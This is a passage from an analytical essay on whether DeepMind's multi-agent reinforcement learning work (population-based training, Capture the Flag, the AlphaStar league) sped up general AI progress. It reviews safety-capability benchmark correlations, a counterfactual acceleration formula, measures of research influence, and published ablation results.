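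Their example of calibration shows how a metric can mix the two things up. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, for which lower is better, combines calibration with accuracy. If a model always states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $q$, a simple version is

$$\text{Brier}=(q-c)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is the calibration error. A model whose confidence is 60 per cent and who is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model whose confidence is 85 per cent and which is right 95 per cent of the time is less well calibrated but has a better Brier score, about 0.06. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy in chat models had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with the Brier score and 20.1 per cent with a measure of calibration error alone.

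AlphaStar's win rate against specially trained opponents has the same flaw, because a stronger player loses less often to everyone. Measuring resistance to exploitation separately would require comparing that win rate with AlphaStar's win rate against ordinary opponents of similar strength.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that a safety property is unimportant. In *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a forum post about their paper, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that scale will not solve. They add that the correlations can change. For example, TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models.

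### Later checks, and the trouble with game agents

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the test but also gives reasons to use it carefully. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They too found that some safety benchmarks, including some on ethics and bias, were more closely related to capabilities benchmarks than to others on the same safety topic. But benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed, and the scoring format had a large effect. When they separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, a shared format predicted similar rankings, but a shared concept did not. Two game measures could likewise agree simply because both are win rates.

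Safety scores may have little to do with harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 per cent covered only known, predefined risks. They also point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, which undermines any ratio that uses such a score as its numerator. Model B still appears achievable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on language-model agents, concludes that safety and capabilities improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by more than general progress would predict.

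The test is harder to apply to DeepMind's agents. Ren and colleagues could give every language model the same questions, but AlphaStar cannot act in an XLand world and the Capture the Flag agents cannot play StarCraft, so a table of each agent's scores across these environments would be mostly empty. Such agents also have no established set of safety benchmarks.

There are also far too few game agents to give a reliable correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for the safety of language-model agents. Across seven models, two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even 18 models were too few to support a claim about an underlying factor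 like the capabilities score.

Researchers could instead train many variants of one agent in XLand, where they would share the same tasks. But the variants would be closely related, and the results would show only which scores correlate within XLand. The test also classifies benchmarks, while the dispute is about how a research project affected the rest of the field.

### Months of acceleration

Critics who worry about powerful AI arriving too early need an estimate of time. A rough formula for counterfactual acceleration is

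$$\Delta t=p\times g\times L,$$

where $p$ is the chance that frontier systems, the most capable of their day, use the method, $g$ is the share of their progress that it supplies, and $L$ is the number of months until someone else would have found it. Imagine that developers have a method for $L$ months longer than they otherwise would, and that it accounts for a share $g$ of their progress in that time. Without it they would have ended the period $gL$ months behind. Multiplying by $p$ allows for the chance that they never use it.

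Here are two cases with invented numbers. In the first, frontier systems have a 30 per cent chance of using the method, it supplies 5 per cent of progress, and another group would have found it in a year:

$$0.3\times0.05\times12=0.18\text{ months},$$

or about five days. In the second, they certainly use it, it supplies 20 per cent of progress, and the head start is two years:

$$1\times0.2\times24=4.8\text{ months}.$$

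The second result is nearly 27 times the first. No one has measured any of the three quantities for DeepMind's projects, so a critic could believe the second set of numbers and a defender the first.

The formula does at least help rule out one bad argument, in which a critic takes $p$ from a broad definition of "the method" and $L$ from a narrow one. If the method is learning by playing against other agents, $p$ may be close to 1, but $L$ must be tiny, since IBM's researchers were using self-play in 1992. If it is AlphaStar's particular league, $L$ could be longer, but $p$ is much less certain.

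$L$ should count only the months in which developers would have used the method. Suppose DeepMind published a method in 2019, another laboratory would have found it in 2020, and frontier developers had no use for it until 2024. The one-year head start accelerated nothing, because the method would have been available by 2024 anyway.

The formula leaves out how research influences what people choose to work on. AlphaStar may have persuaded other companies to invest in RL, which would add to the acceleration. It may also have kept talented people working on StarCraft instead of improving language models, in which case the effect on frontier systems might even be negative.

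### Citations, patents, staff and ablations

Citation counts are the easiest evidence to collect and are mostly relevant to $p$. A paper may cite AlphaStar because it uses the league, but it may also be criticising the league or need an example of successful RL for its introduction. Counts also miss some influence, because companies don't have to publish how they train their models.

Economists face a similar problem with patents. In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (1993), Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested whether inventors learn more from others nearby. Firms in the same industry often cluster in the same place, so a simple count of local citations would have been misleading. The economists therefore matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology and about the same time. The citing patents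 were more likely than the controls to come from the same area as the patent they cited.

A researcher could estimate AlphaStar's influence by matching papers that cite it with RL papers from the same year that don't, then checking whether the citing papers more often train agents against exploiters, which are agents trained to find other agents' weaknesses. A large difference would be better evidence of influence than a raw citation count. It still wouldn't show that AlphaStar caused the difference, because researchers already interested in this kind of training are more likely to cite it.

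Patents on AI methods are also an imperfect measure, because a company can patent a method and never use it. Their filing dates may be more useful. If two groups independently filed for much the same method within a few months of each other, $L$ was probably short.

Staff moves can reveal influence that does not appear in citations. Someone who leaves DeepMind for another laboratory brings practical knowledge, including what the team tried without success. But that person also brings general skill, and the new employer might otherwise have hired someone equally skilled. A move is stronger evidence of spillover if the new laboratory soon adopts an unusual technique from the old project, and stronger still if similar laboratories that hired nobody from the project did not adopt it.

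Ablations come closest to measuring $g$. But DeepMind ran its ablations in the original games, and a component that was essential in StarCraft may add nothing to a language model. A more informative experiment would be to train a frontier system twice, once with the borrowed method and once with the best available substitute. Without a substitute, the result would exaggerate the method's contribution. Only the system's developer could run this experiment, and it would be very expensive.

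## Experiments on population-based training and Capture the Flag

Population-based training (PBT) had worked on translation and image tasks before DeepMind used it on a team game, so a company that uses PBT today is not necessarily reusing anything from the multi-agent projects. The Capture the Flag project added several components of its own, and its ablations show roughly how much each one improved the agents' play.

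### How population-based training works

Before training a neural network, researchers must choose its *hyperparameters*, the settings that govern how it learns, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update changes the network. They can train many networks at once with random settings and keep the best, but this uses most of the computing on networks they will discard. They can also train a few, study the results and try again, which may take months. With either method, they usually fix the settings, or a schedule for changing them, before training starts.

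PBT starts out like the random search, but weak networks give up partway through and continue from a copy of a stronger one. In the version that Jaderberg and colleagues used most for games, the procedure is roughly this:

```
start N networks with random weights and random settings
for each network, in parallel, until training ends:
    train for one step with the network's own settings
    measure its score
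    if enough steps have passed since its last change:
        if its score is in the bottom 20% of the population:
            pick a network at random from the top 20%
            copy that network's weights and settings
            multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2
return the network with the highest score
```

Here is an invented example with four agents, where the weakest simply copies the strongest at each check:

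| Agent | Learning rate | Score, first check | Change | Score, second check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 60 | none | 70 | none |
| B | 0.0005 | 52 | none | 66 | none |
| C | 0.0020 | 45 | none | 50 | copies D, new rate 0.00064 |
| D | 0.0100 | 12 | copies A, new rate 0.0008 | 75 | none |

D's learning rate was far too high. After the first check, D has A's skill and a slightly lower learning rate than A. The lower rate works better, so C copies D and tries an even lower one. The best learning rate often falls during training, and the population's rates have started to fall too, without anybody writing a schedule.

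Population-based training takes no longer than one ordinary training run, because the networks train in parallel. It is also easy to adopt, since a laboratory that already runs random searches only has to add a shared store for the networks' weights and scores.

The score that decides who copies whom can differ from the objective that the networks train on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two workers that should maximise

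$$Q=1.2-(x^2+y^2),$$

but cannot train on $Q$ directly. One worker's training shrinks only $x$ and the other's shrinks only $y$. Both start with $x=y=0.9$. Left alone, each gets one number down to zero and stays stuck on the other, with $Q=1.2-0.81=0.39$. Under PBT, the worse worker copies the better one every four steps and slightly changes its direction, and the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from the changes of direction.

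### Results outside multi-agent games

The 2017 paper covered machine translation and image generation, which have nothing to do with games, as well as several single-agent tasks. It measured translation with BLEU, which scores a machine's output by its overlap with human translations, and image generation with the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are.

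| Task | Networks | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU, test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |

The game experiments compared PBT with a random search that used the same number of networks. The translation baseline was harder to beat because other researchers had already tuned its settings extensively, both by hand and with automated search. The gain of 0.35 is small, and Jaderberg and colleagues used a small transformer that was not representative of the best systems of the time. More interestingly, PBT found much the same unusual learning-rate schedule as the experts had, in which the rate started very low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed.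 For *dropout*, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, it found a schedule that no one would have been likely to try. One dropout rate rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again.

Population-based training (PBT) contributed at least a little to general capabilities from the start. In machine translation, its main value was perhaps in replacing a good deal of expert labour. It did not give the network a new ability.

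An ablation on four 3D tasks, with 20 networks each, compared full PBT with versions that only copied weights or only adjusted settings. Full PBT beat random search on all four tasks, while copying alone did so on only two and adjusting alone on only one. On one of these tasks, random search scored 77.4, the partial versions 56.3 and 44.2, and full PBT 87.5. On the toy problem, by contrast, copying accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

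PBT also needs a fairly large population. On the Atari game Amidar, PBT did worse than training without it when there were ten networks (1,511 points against 1,742), but much better when there were 80 (3,018 against 2,055). Because PBT greedily favours whatever scores best now, a small population soon runs out of alternatives. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew for the image and Atari experiments, every surviving network descended from a single original network.

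*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), a later paper on a modified version of PBT, describes this weakness more directly: greedy selection can hurt performance later in training, and networks trained with PBT then perform worse than those trained with a good hand-tuned schedule. For example, lowering the learning rate often brings a quick gain but slows later progress, and PBT favors the quick gain. This is hard to reconcile with the translation result unless the problem depends on the task, which it probably does. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every developer of large models would want PBT.

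### Thirty players and two objectives

A player scores in Capture the Flag by touching the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home, but only if the team's own flag is there. Players can tag opponents with a gadget like a laser gun, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they hold. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw an 84-by-84-pixel image 15 times a second and each time chose one of 540 combinations of movements. Training took about 450,000 games, all two against two, on randomly generated maps.

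Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together. To fill a match, the program picked one agent at random and then three more of similar skill, using *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use to turn results into predicted chances of winning. If $q$ is the first agent's estimated chance of beating a candidate, the program chose that candidate with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(q-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

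The weight is greatest at $q=0.5$, an even match, and falls to about 5.6% of that maximum at $q=0.9$. An agent was therefore roughly 18 times as likely to meet a particular player of equal skill as a particular player it would beat nine times in ten. This matchmaking helped keep the autocurriculum at about the right difficulty. The program then split the four players into teams at random, so agents also had to adapt to different teammates.

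Because one result is a poor guide to 4,500 actions, the agents trained on rewards for 13 events along the way, such as picking up a flag or seeing an opponent capture one, and each agent had its own table of how much each event was worth. This gives two objectives. Slightly simplified, the inner one for agent $p$ is

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid w_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right],$$

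where $\pi_p$ is the agent's policy, $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event at step $t$, and $w_p$ is the table that turns events into rewards. In words, the agent learns to collect as much as it can of its own private reward. The outer objective is

$$J_{\text{outer}}(w_p,\phi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})\right],$$

where $\phi_p$ stands for the agent's hyperparameters. In words, the program searches for rewards and settings such that an agent trained with them wins matches. Both averages run over maps, teammates and opponents.

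Ordinary RL handled the inner objective and PBT the outer one. Suppose one agent's table gives 1 point for picking up a flag and 1 for capturing it, while another's gives 1 and 6. The first agent may grab plenty of flags and neglect to bring them home. If it loses to the second often enough, it takes over the second agent's policy, reward table and settings, each with a 5 per cent chance of a change of 20 per cent up or down. It then plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again. (The threshold for copying was 70 per cent, but the wording in the paper is ambiguous. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, took it to mean that the weaker agent's chances were less than 70 per cent as high as the stronger one's.)

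Early in training, the agents' rewards gave a lot of weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base.

DeepMind's 2019 announcement, by Jaderberg and colleagues, describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won. This is true only of the outer objective. The designers chose the 13 events and decided which would initially be rewarded and which penalized, and evolution then adjusted the size of each reward or penalty. The agents therefore did not have to discover that losing a flag is bad, though they had much less help than a hand-written strategy would have given them.

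### The network and its memory

The agent's network has a fast part, which updates at every step, and a slow part, which updates only every 5 to 20 steps, or about once a second. PBT tuned the interval. The slow part predicts how the situation will develop until its next update, and the fast part revises that prediction as new images arrive. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbb{Q}\,\|\,\mathbb{P}),$$

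where $R$ is the total discounted reward, $\mathbb{P}$ is the slow part's prediction, $\mathbb{Q}$ is the fast part's revised version, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The second term penalises revisions, so the fast part departs from the prediction only when that pays. The idea is to encourage plans that last longer than a fifteenth of a second. Adding further layers to the hierarchy made little difference.

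Both parts can also write to and read from an external memory, which matters because every match takes place on a new map. Once an agent had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories from those entrances.

To test what the network had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent would soon be in the opponents' base, and checked whether a simple statistical model could answer them from the network's internal activity. On whether both flags were lying loose, the model scored 91 per cent with the full agent and 70 per cent with a self-play agent, where guessing would score 50. Individual artificial neurons responded to particular facts, such as a teammate holding the flag.

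### Playing against people

Forty people with experience of similar games played in the tournament, in random teams with and against agents. They did not know which players were machines and could not talk to one another. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won just 5 per cent of their games against pairs of agents.

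PCGamesN, a games magazine, reported ratings of just under 1,600 for the agents, just over 1,300 for strong human players (the best fifth) and around 1,050 for average ones. Jaderberg and colleagues predict results by adding teammates' ratings, and by their formula two players at 1,600 should beat two at 1,300 about 97 per cent of the time.

Some of this advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. The agents took 258 milliseconds to react when an opponent came into view, while people took 559, and 80 per cent of the agents' tags hit, compared with 48 per cent of people's. People, however, had a sharper picture and finer controls, and made 17 per cent of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5 per cent for the agents.

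To find out how much speed and aim mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues handicapped the trained agents. They first discarded some of the agents' successful tags. Reducing accuracy to 40 per cent in this way lowered the agents' chance of beating a mid-level scripted bot from 100 to 90 per cent. When the researchers lengthened the time to a successful tag, the win rate didn't change up to 375 milliseconds, and it was 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds. These tests used a bot, so they don't show how the handicapped agents would have done against good human players.

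In a later, more convincing experiment, DeepMind trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. These agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, yet strong players won only 21 per cent of their games against them, and intermediate players 12 per cent. Fast reactions and good aim clearly helped the original agents, but cannot fully explain their success.

Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents. Unlike the tournament players, they could talk freely, and they always faced the same two agents, which had stopped learning. Each game used a new map. After twelve hours of practice, the testers had won 25 per cent of games and drawn 6.3 per cent.

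The two testers did far better on a single complex map that the agents had never trained on. Within six hours they were winning consistently. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. IEEE Spectrum noted that this result appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper. The result comes from only one pair of testers on one map, but it deserves more prominence because it suggests that the constantly changing maps had kept people from learning to exploit the agents' predictable habits.

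Players in the tournament rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, was less impressed. In comments reported by PBS, he said that each agent simply responds to the conditions it observes, whereas people can check in with one another. The agents' behaviour partly supports him, since they coordinated without communicating. Midway through training they often followed their teammates around, but later they mostly stopped. DeepMind interprets this as a sign that they had learned to divide up the work.

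### Which component did the work

Jaderberg and colleagues trained five versions of the agent. The simplest played only against copies of itself and received a reward only for the final result. Its rating stayed close to that of an agent that moves at random. When the same agent received points for events under Quake's own scoring system, it learned but levelled off below the strong human players. The full agent passed average players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000.

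The clearest numbers for the intermediate versions come from a side test called *fetch*, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can on an unfamiliar map. Scripted bots averaged 14 flags per match.

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Network | Flags in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | copies of itself | Quake's points | ordinary | 9 |
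| Population | 30 agents | Quake's points | ordinary | 14 |
| Population, learned reward | 30 agents | evolved | ordinary | 23 |
| Full agent | 30 agents | evolved | two timescales, with memory | 37 |

The population added 5 flags, the learned reward 9 and the network 14. As percentages, these gains are almost equal (56, 64 and 61 per cent), so the table does not clearly show that the network was the most important component. The order in which the components were added may also matter, but nobody reported how the two-timescale network performs with plain self-play.

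Each step also changed more than one thing. Adding the population gave each agent a variety of partners and opponents, but it also introduced PBT, which tunes hyperparameters and copies good networks. Only the variety of partners and opponents is specific to multi-agent training, and the 2017 results show that PBT can raise scores in single-player games. Playing one another may therefore have contributed little to those 5 flags. But fetch has no opponents, so fetch scores probably understate what the agents learned from facing many different ones.

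The step to a learned reward has a similar problem. Quake's points include no penalties, while the evolving agents started with penalties for being tagged and for letting opponents take the flag. None of the five versions kept these starting rewards fixed throughout training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from evolution and how much from the designers' choice of signs.

The gain from the network is easier to interpret, although it includes whatever the memory contributed. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on fetch alone, those with the ordinary network scored 30 flags and those with the two-timescale network scored 44. The difference is again 14, this time without any training against opponents. The network also seems to have changed how the agents played, since only agents with the two timescales waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.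 But better memory and longer plans are advances in single-agent RL as much as in multi-agent RL.

To a critic, Capture the Flag is good evidence that DeepMind found a combination of methods that produced much stronger players, but poor evidence that *multi-agent* training was the decisive part. Jaderberg and colleagues argued that their framework assumes little about the game and should therefore work in many multi-agent systems. By 2019 they had extended it to the full version of Quake III, with professional maps and other game modes, where early results were competitive. That is still the same game, and it shows less breadth than the PBT paper's results on translation and images. The ablations showed that the two-timescale network was worth 14 flags in fetch, but did not measure what it would add to a different kind of system.

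## Experiments on the AlphaStar league

The AlphaStar ablations come closer to showing how much agents gained from playing one another, which the Capture the Flag ablations could not show. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) varied the choice of opponents while keeping the rest of the training the same. They also tested agents that had no human games to learn from.

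### Why self-play can go in circles

In a *transitive* game, a player who beats you also beats everyone you can beat. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper.

Plain self-play can fail badly in such a game. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock, and in each round it learns the best reply to its latest version only:

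| Round | New policy | Against the previous version | Against the original (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always paper | wins | wins |
| 2 | always scissors | wins | loses |
| 3 | always rock | wins | draws |

The agent beats its predecessor every time, so training looks like steady progress, but after three rounds it is back where it started.

DeepMind compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors because neither game has a single best strategy. Very roughly, an early attack beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, and early defences beat the attack. But a player who builds those defences may fall behind one who invested in the economy.

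*Fictitious play*, which George Brown described in 1951, avoids the cycle by replying to all past versions equally. After rock and then paper, the agent faces an opponent who plays each half the time. Paper wins half the games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half, so the agent keeps playing paper. Scissors becomes the best reply only after paper has become more common among the past versions. Over many rounds, the mixture approaches a third each of rock, paper and scissors, which is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

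### Starting from human games

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using a separate network for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg). The networks learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22 per cent. The researchers then continued the training on 16,000 wins by much stronger players.

They also summarised the strategy in each recording as a statistic called $z$. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. Giving the network a different $z$ encourages it to follow a different plan.

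StarCraft is hard to explore without such help. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually do worse if it tries aircraft, because it has to follow a long, exact series of steps to build them and then learn to control them. Random experiments almost never get that far.

Human games also guided the later reinforcement learning. The basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training also penalised agents for departing from the imitated policy and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a human strategy. Imitation followed by RL resembles the way companies train language models, but it was not new in 2019, as AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, had also started from human games.

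### Main agents, exploiters and frozen players

Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each race. Each one periodically added a copy of itself to the league, where the copy remained as an opponent but no longer learned. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Reset to the imitated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | current main agents and all past players | every 2 billion steps | never |
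| Main exploiter | 3 | main agents (earlier versions if it wins too rarely) | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
| League exploiter | 6 | all past players | after beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

If a main exploiter finds an early attack that the Protoss main agent cannot stop, it wins most of its games, leaves a frozen copy in the league and restarts from the imitated policy. The main agent then keeps playing the frozen copy until it learns to stop the attack, while the exploiter looks for another weakness. The exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player, and its strategy may be easy to beat. League exploiters instead look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat.

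A main agent played 35 per cent of its games in self-play against the latest main agents of all three races, and 50 per cent against past players of every kind. The other 15 per cent were against old main agents that it could no longer beat and against past main exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues counted a rock-paper-scissors cycle whenever each of three players beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. The finished league contained about 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents were a minority of the players, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the league seems to have kept them from cycling through strategies without improving.

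### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's version, *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If agent $A$ is learning and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of available players, it meets player $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}.$$

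The default weighting is $f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ means more games against the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

Here is an invented example with three past players and $p=2$:

| Past player | Agent's win rate | Equal choice | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
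|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Y | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Z | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

For player Z, the hard weighting is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The three weights add up to 0.90, so Z gets about 71 per cent of the games.

The hard weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}$, pushes the agent to improve its worst match-up instead of its average. An agent that always beats nine opponents and always loses to a tenth has an average win rate of 90 per cent. It would face the opponent it loses to in only 10 per cent of its games if all ten were equally likely to be chosen, but in every game under $f_{\text{hard}}$.

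### Two versions of AlphaStar

The figures for the January and October versions are easy to confuse:

| | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only | all three |
| Maps played | 1 | 4 |
| View in the main matches | whole map at once | movable camera |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Human opponents | two professionals | players on the public ladder |

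DeepMind reported that each January agent had up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft practice. Each agent had its own objective, such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit, and this objective changed during training. In the final league, agents had three fixed roles instead.

The final league used 384 TPUs and ran up to 192,000 matches at once. Once trained, an agent could play on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

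The test took place on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which gives players a rating similar to Elo:

| Race | Rating after imitation only | Final rating | Final agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 wins in 30 games |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 wins in 30 games |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 wins in 30 games |

These ratings placed all three final agents in Grandmaster. DeepMind's figure of 99.8 per cent is relative to the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The professional player TLO was rated about 6,336. The imitation-only agents averaged 3,699, which was above 84 per cent of players.

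Eighteen wins in 30 is a good result on a service that matches players with opponents of similar strength, but 30 games is a small sample. If all the opponents had been equally strong, the paper's formula would give a standard error of about 130 points for the Zerg agent's rating. This uncertainty hardly affects the main result, because a player rated 300 points lower would still be above 99.5 per cent of players.

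AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to join the experiment. Vinyals and colleagues limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it typically waited another 370 before looking again. On average it made slightly more effective actions per minute than the human players, but its fastest bursts were slower than theirs. TLO, who advised the project and co-wrote the paper, wrote that its control "doesn't feel superhuman". Anonymity made the ratings fairer, but it also meant nobody could practise against AlphaStar and learn its habits, so the ratings don't measure how exploitable it was.

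### What the ablations found

Running the whole league many times would have taken too much compute, so Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller test of Protoss against Protoss on one map. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, about 5 per cent of what one agent completed in the full run, judging by the reported training speed. The test has its own rating scale, on which a bot that does nothing scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

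| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| plus human strategies ($z$) | 1,540 |
| plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the "very easy" bot. More surprisingly, RL added only 84 points to the imitated policy when human games had no further influence on training. Including the penalty and the human strategies added another 520 points. Human data was therefore useful throughout training, probably because it kept agents from abandoning strategies they had not yet learned to use well.

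The exploiters added 284 points. The paper gives two formulas for converting such a gap into a win rate and treats them as roughly equal. They give win rates of 67 and 76 per cent, either of which is a clear but moderate improvement.

The exploiters had a larger effect on a measure of how hard a whole league is to exploit. The measure is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its best mixture of players. The score was 6 per cent with main agents alone, 35 per cent with main exploiters added and 62 per cent with both kinds of exploiter.

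The method of choosing opponents mattered in a similar way:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play alone were almost as strong as those trained with a mixture of self-play and prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), but they lost much more of their ability to beat their earlier versions. Agents trained with PFSP alone kept that ability but learned slowly. The mixture combined the advantages of both methods, although its rating was only 21 points higher than that of self-play alone.

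These comparisons may slightly overstate the value of the full league, because the test opponents included league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for them. But the short runs may also understate it, because cycles and forgetting have more time to harm training in 44 days than in a run a twentieth as long.

Other tests looked at the network. Vinyals and colleagues added components one at a time and measured how often an imitation-trained agent beat the elite bot:

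| Network | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| plus choosing when to act next | 7% |
| plus a pointer network, which picks out individual units | 36% |
| plus a transformer, which relates units to one another | 71% |
| plus scatter connections, which place unit information on the map | 87% |

The pointer network and the transformer, both already published, brought the largest gains. Scatter connections, which were new, added 16 points. At least in this test, AlphaStar benefited more from general research on neural networks than from its own additions to that research.

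During training, a second part of AlphaStar's network estimated the agent's chance of winning. When this part was also given information about the opponent's side of the game, which AlphaStar never had in a real match, the agent's win rate against a fixed set of opponents rose from 22 to 82 per cent. This was one of the largest effects in the experiments. The method is easy to use in a simulator, where all the information is available, but often impossible elsewhere.

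Doubling AlphaStar's action limit reduced its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, so faster clicking did not explain its strength. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents focused more on controlling individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

### Imitation or multi-agent training?

After learning to imitate human players, AlphaStar played at the level of a good amateur on the public ladder. League training then raised its average rating by about 2,350 points, to Grandmaster level, so AlphaStar was not mostly a copy of human players.

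But this rise reflects everything that happened during RL, including the continuing influence of human games. In the ablations, RL achieved little without that influence. Imitation and multi-agent training therefore depended on each other, and the credit can't sensibly be split between them by percentage.

The best available estimate of what DeepMind's league added to older methods is its improvement over self-play, which is decades old. In the short test, self-play with human guidance reached 1,519 points and the full league reached 1,824, a gain of 305. The league also had better memory and lower exploitability. A critic who thinks the league sped up AI in general should start from this improvement, not from the whole distance between a beginner and a Grandmaster.

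Even that estimate has a weakness, because adding exploiters to a league adds agents and so increases the total training. Vinyals and colleagues did not report a comparison in which the main agents received the same extra computing without exploiters.

### TStarBot-X

The first detailed attempt to follow AlphaStar's training method with far less computing had mixed results. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a StarCraft II agent built at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. DeepMind had published pseudocode, training settings and a description of the network, and the human games were public. Han and colleagues simplified the problem to Zerg against Zerg on one map, without the camera restriction. Their network had 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million.

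Their whole system processed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated new data at about 1/73. These ratios somewhat overstate the difference, since AlphaStar had to learn three races and four maps.

Even the imitation stage required some work that the published recipe barely covered. An agent trained directly on the human games beat the elite bot 68 per cent of the time. Most of the recorded actions were routine, so Han and colleagues gave the most common ones less weight and rare ones more. This raised the win rate to 85 per cent, and further training on games by strong players raised it to 90.

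They then built a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents improved, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. The other agents in the league also used few kinds of units.

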